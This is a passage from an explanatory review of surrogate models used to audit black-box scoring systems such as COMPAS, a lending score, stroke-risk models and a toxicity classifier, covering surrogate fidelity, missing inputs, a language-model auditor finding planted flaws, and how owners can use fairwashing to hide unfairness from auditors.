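| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

For Chicago, the forest has a third less squared error than the additive curves, so the score probably contains interactions that the curves miss. Adding pairwise terms to the curves reduces their squared error by only 8%.

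On Lending Club, a pairwise term in the model of the outcomes showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than from 2009 on. The effect was much weaker in the surrogate of the lender's score. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its score slowly as conditions changed.

For COMPAS, the two models agreed on the effect of previous offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed in four places:

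- At ages 18 and 19 the surrogate showed low risk, whereas the outcomes showed the highest risk of any age.
- Above 70 the confidence bands no longer overlapped.
- The score gave African Americans more risk, and white people less, than the outcomes supported.
- It gave women more risk, and men less, than the outcomes supported.

The age results are based on few people. The data cover fewer than 7,000 defendants, of whom 3% were between 18 and 20 and 0.5% (about 35 people) were over 70. Tan and colleagues also warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination against African Americans.

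### When the data lack some of the inputs

The COMPAS surrogate matches the score poorly. If scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a typical error of 2.0 means an R² of about 0.5. Tan and colleagues suspected missing inputs and devised a test for them. If the score uses an input that the auditor lacks, and that input also helps predict the outcome, then the auditor's models of the score and of the outcome should make larger errors for the same people. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS. For the other three scores, the correlation was at most 0.03.

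The test cannot detect a missing input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, which is a serious gap for a fairness audit. A correlation could also arise from an interaction that both models leave out. That seems unlikely for COMPAS, because a random forest, which can represent interactions, did no better.

COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items, but the data Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) used in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* included none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. According to its documentation, the COMPAS score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales. An additive surrogate may therefore have had the right form and still failed for lack of data. Rudin and colleagues argue that, in an earlier additive reconstruction of COMPAS, the age curve will absorb the effect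 of missing answers if age is correlated with them. The same criticism applies to the curves in *Distill-and-Compare*.

Rudin and colleagues isolated the effect of age on the COMPAS score by assuming that the score is additive and that a criminal record or a worrying answer can only raise it. Under these assumptions, the people with the lowest score at each age have nothing else against them, so their scores trace the age curve, whatever items are missing from the data. On the raw score scale, the curve falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that, whereas the documentation describes a straight line. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica had concluded that it does, using a regression that assumed a straight-line effect of age.

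The two reconstructions disagree about the youngest defendants. Rudin and colleagues' age curve is highest at 18, while Tan and colleagues' surrogate shows low risk at that age. Both could be right, because the surrogate's curve includes the effect of any missing answers that correlate with being 18, and Rudin and colleagues' curve is meant to exclude it. An auditor who could query COMPAS would settle the matter by changing only a defendant's age. Without queries, no one can verify Rudin and colleagues' assumptions either, as they acknowledge.

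### Stroke models with planted flaws

Liu and Yang had the opposite kind of access. Their auditor could query each model freely, and they knew in advance what was wrong with it. They used the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. With 25 inputs recorded on entry to the trial, they trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months, and the same four kinds to predict death or dependency. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, for a total of 32 models. Each copy had one of the following flaws:

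- a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients whose log-odds were 1.0 too low;
- a reversed risk factor, such as a model in which drowsiness lowers the risk;
- an implausible step of 1.0 in the log-odds at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run code that returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients it made up, but could not see the model's weights. The prompt described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before the first run, and a program applied them. Each model got three independent audits. Each audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool, and a single call could query many patients.

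Each audit had to produce a surrogate made of straight lines, bends and products of two inputs. The language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms. An analyst's surrogate had 42, consisting of smooth curves for the continuous inputs, linear terms for the rest, and two interactions.

| Audited models | Analyst's surrogate, R² | Language model's surrogate, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.988 | 0.995 |
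| Explainable boosting machine | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Boosted trees | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| All 32 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

The neural networks were the hardest to match, although Liu and Yang had expected the trees to be. Access to the weights hardly helped. On the two clean networks, R² was 0.951 with them and 0.947 without.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, the weakest of the reversed factors. Each model was audited three times and the three audits always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes in 24 models. A script that used only queries found the flaw in all 24, but it was written by people who knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had to rely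 on its own medical knowledge.

Of the language model's 1,089 reports that a program could check against the audited model, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the tree-based models, whose outputs are made of steps anyway. Another 164 reports, or 15% of those checked, described something that the program couldn't find in the model. Reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were especially unreliable: 21 matched a planted reversal, but at most one of the other 92 passed.

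This is less of a burden for someone who audits neural networks, because the planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, and audits of the networks produced only about four reports per run, compared with about 20 for the tree-based models. But 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem, so being listed first doesn't show that a problem is real.

Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising relationships in the clean models held for patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships did, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Keeping only the relationships that also held in the training data raised the figure to 33%, about the same as the 30% for an ordinary regression scan of that data. Much of a faithful description of a model is therefore noise that the model learned.

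### Could the surrogates have concealed the flaws?

The R² scores measure the surrogate's fit, while the flaw counts come from a separate list of problems that GPT-6 Astra compiled by running its own calculations on the model's outputs. The scoring doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra found a flaw from the surrogate's terms, from the surrogate's errors or by probing the model directly. The study is therefore strong evidence that querying a model can reveal flaws of this kind, but not that a person would find them by reading a surrogate.

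A reader of the analyst's surrogate would have missed the flaws in all eight planted subgroups. The surrogate's two interactions are age with unconsciousness and age with total anterior circulation syndrome, a severe type of stroke. Neither matches any of the planted subgroups, so the surrogate cannot represent those flaws and can only spread part of each one over its other terms.

The two subgroup flaws in the neural networks affected women with hemianopia (loss of half the visual field) and women with total anterior circulation syndrome. The table shows how much each flaw adds to the surrogate's mean squared error, assuming half the patients are women and sex is unrelated to either condition.

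| Patients whose log-odds are 1.0 too low | Share of patients | Error added if the surrogate ignores the flaw | Error added after its single-input terms adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hemianopia | 8% | 0.08 | 0.034 |
| Women with total anterior circulation syndrome | 13% | 0.13 | 0.048 |

If the surrogates' errors are roughly normal, their published average errors on the neural networks imply a total mean squared error of about 0.14 for the analyst's surrogate and 0.11 for the language model's. Each total is large enough to include the error from either flaw. Nobody could have spotted the flaws from the fidelity score, because each would lower R² by only 0.02 or 0.03, and the analyst's R² already varied from 0.904 to 0.945 across the eight networks.

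The terms of the analyst's surrogate would also have misled a reader. In the first case, the surrogate would understate risk by 0.5 for everyone with hemianopia, including men, and by 0.16 for all women. The language model's surrogate could include a product of sex and hemianopia, which would represent the flaw exactly, but a reader might easily overlook it among 128 terms.

The same kind of flaw is much easier to notice in a model that the surrogate otherwise matches. The analyst's surrogate can reproduce a clean logistic regression almost perfectly, so its lowest score on a logistic regression, 0.968, almost certainly belongs to a flawed copy. In a neural network, a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary interactions.

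Searching the surrogate's errors works better than reading its terms. The script fits the model's log-odds using only single-input terms, then adds an indicator for a candidate subgroup and estimates the indicator's coefficient. For women with hemianopia, the coefficient should be close to −1.0, with a standard error of about 0.02 given the 11,749 patients in the training set, so the flaw would be unmistakable once the script tested that subgroup. GPT-6 Astra found all eight subgroup flaws in every run.

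These flaws were large, were of three kinds announced in advance, and occurred in models trained on a single, well-known dataset. It is still unknown how well either method would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described beforehand.

### The objection that a surrogate is a second model

Rudin objects to the whole approach, arguing that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time wrongly explains one case in ten. The defendant or loan applicant in that case gets a false reason, and nobody can tell which cases these are. Adding a surrogate also means troubleshooting two models instead of one.

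Even perfect agreement would not answer the objection, because the surrogate might use different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is a reoffending model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Since all three are correlated, a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that a person is predicted to be arrested because they are black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, and proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

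The usual reply is that an auditor can use a surrogate without trusting it, by measuring how often it is wrong and testing anything odd in its curves on F, as Tan and colleagues did with the FICO credit network. They also point out that a surrogate can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, whereas many other audits test one or two protected traits chosen in advance. Liu and Yang similarly recommend using a language model to generate possible problems, a program to check each one on F, and a person to read only those the check confirms.

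This reply seems right when the auditor can query F, but much weaker when they can't. The disputes over COMPAS's age and race effects remain unresolved because no outsider could run follow-up queries on it. The reply also doesn't help a person who is given the surrogate's output as the reason for a decision, since nobody checks each case. And follow-up queries only catch false alarms. If the surrogate misses a flaw in F, its curves can look normal and leave the auditor with no hypothesis to test, so an auditor should search the surrogate's errors as well.

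Rudin makes a strong case for replacing the black-box model COMPAS with a readable one, because three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending equally well.

### Surrogates supplied by the model's owner

If the model's owner, rather than the auditor, supplies the surrogate, the owner can choose one that matches the model well but makes it look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how easy this is. They trained random forests on census incomes and on ProPublica's reoffending data, then searched for short lists of if-then rules that agreed with the forest on most people but treated the groups more equally. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

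On the income data, the best rule list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people, and its gap between men and women was 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the forest. On the reoffending data, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%. The lists also made the sensitive trait look unimportant. On the income data, sex was the second most influential input in the forest but the least influential in the rule list.

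Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack with other surrogates, including logistic regression. Logistic regression is both an additive model in log-odds and a single-index model, so this result applies directly to both families. They audited four kinds of model, including a deep neural network, with four measures of unfairness. In every reported combination, a logistic surrogate showed less than half of the model's unfairness while its agreement with the model exceeded the value in the last column of the table.

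| Data | Groups compared | Neural network's gap in positive predictions | Surrogate's agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | men and women | 0.16 | over 92% |
| Bank marketing | ages 30–60 and others | 0.09 | over 96% |
| Reoffending | African American and white | 0.28 | over 81% |
| Credit card default | men and women | 0.03 | over 90% |

Some arithmetic shows why high agreement gives so little protection. Suppose that the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share d of people, and that the smaller group makes up a share w of the population. If all the disagreements fall in the smaller group and go in the same direction, they change its rate of positive predictions by d/w. No other arrangement changes the gap more, so

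|gap(g) − gap(F)| ≤ d/w.

With two groups of equal size and 92% agreement, the right-hand side is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, which is enough to erase the neural network's entire gap on the income data. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, even 98% agreement allows an error of 0.20.

Testing the surrogate on new people doesn't expose the manipulation. In the 2021 experiments, surrogates were about as unfair, and agreed with the model about as often, for new people as for those the owner had used to build them. Updating the model doesn't reliably expose the manipulation either. One surrogate built to make a neural network look fairer agreed with it on 95% of people. It also agreed with three other models trained on the same data for 93% to 95% of people.

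*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) examines how a surrogate's agreement with the audited model varies between subgroups. Agreement varied significantly more in manipulated surrogates than in honest ones, even when the manipulator knew about the test. An auditor who uses this test should also record the direction of the errors, because a surrogate can be equally faithful to the model for men and women and still hide a gap between the model's predictions for the two groups.

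Fairwashing works only on an auditor who accepts the surrogate in place of the network. An auditor who can query the network on people whose group is known has a simpler defence, which is to measure the network's own gap between groups. A thousand people from each group are enough to estimate that gap to within about 0.04.

Measuring the network directly assumes that the owner answers the queries honestly. An owner who recognises an audit could return fairer answers than real customers get. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) considers an auditor who also has data from another source, such as a scrape of the owner's website. If the auditor knows how closely the two sources should agree, a mismatch reveals manipulation. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to rely on the owner's answers and has no defence against manipulation.

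### Checking explanations of single decisions

Owners may also give a separate explanation with each decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of a company that screens job applications and wants to seem fair. Rejected applicants could pool their decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent, but this only works if several cases fall inside the region each explanation covers.

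If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the auditing method that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, up to constants and logarithms. Here γ is the error rate above which an explanation counts as bad, ε₁ is the relative tolerance on that threshold, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations. With all three at 0.1 and regions that contain a tenth of the population, the formula gives about 100,000. With regions of one in 20,000, the limit in their example with ten inputs, it gives 200 million. Their conclusion is that groups of users can never be in a position to guarantee that such explanations are honest, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could be.

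More access helps because this auditor sees only the cases that happen to turn up. Someone who could query the model at realistic points inside a chosen region could test that one explanation with a few hundred queries, without waiting for applicants to land there. An explanation that passes this test can still mislead about the reasons for the model's decisions, even though it matches the decisions themselves.

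### How many queries it takes to reproduce a disparity

Even a surrogate built in good faith may match a network's outputs well before it reproduces the network's treatment of different groups. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured this delay for a classifier that detects toxic comments. They had deliberately biased the classifier by flipping training labels, mostly on comments about marginalised groups, which made its AUC about 0.14 lower for comments about black people than for comments about white people.

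The surrogate was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language network with 110 million parameters. It served only to imitate the classifier and was not itself readable. Its scores agreed well with the classifier's after a few hundred queries, but it needed about 500 to 750 to reproduce the size of the disparity. With fewer queries, it often got the direction right but the size badly wrong. These query counts don't apply to additive or single-index surrogates, which have far fewer parameters to fit but may never match the disparity.

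Hartmann and colleagues therefore search for two surrogates instead of relying on one. Among the surrogates that agree closely with every score obtained so far, they find the one with the largest disparity and the one with the smallest. They then query the model on the comments where these two disagree most, and repeat. The gap between the two disparities measures the auditor's remaining uncertainty about the model's disparity. Because more than one surrogate fits the scores, a dishonest owner can show only the one with the smallest disparity.

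On the toxicity classifier, this method estimated the disparity to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The interval contained the true value in over 95% of checks. On GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger model that inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for balanced sampling. The interval contained the true value less often than for the toxicity classifier, probably because the small surrogates were too different from the model they imitated.
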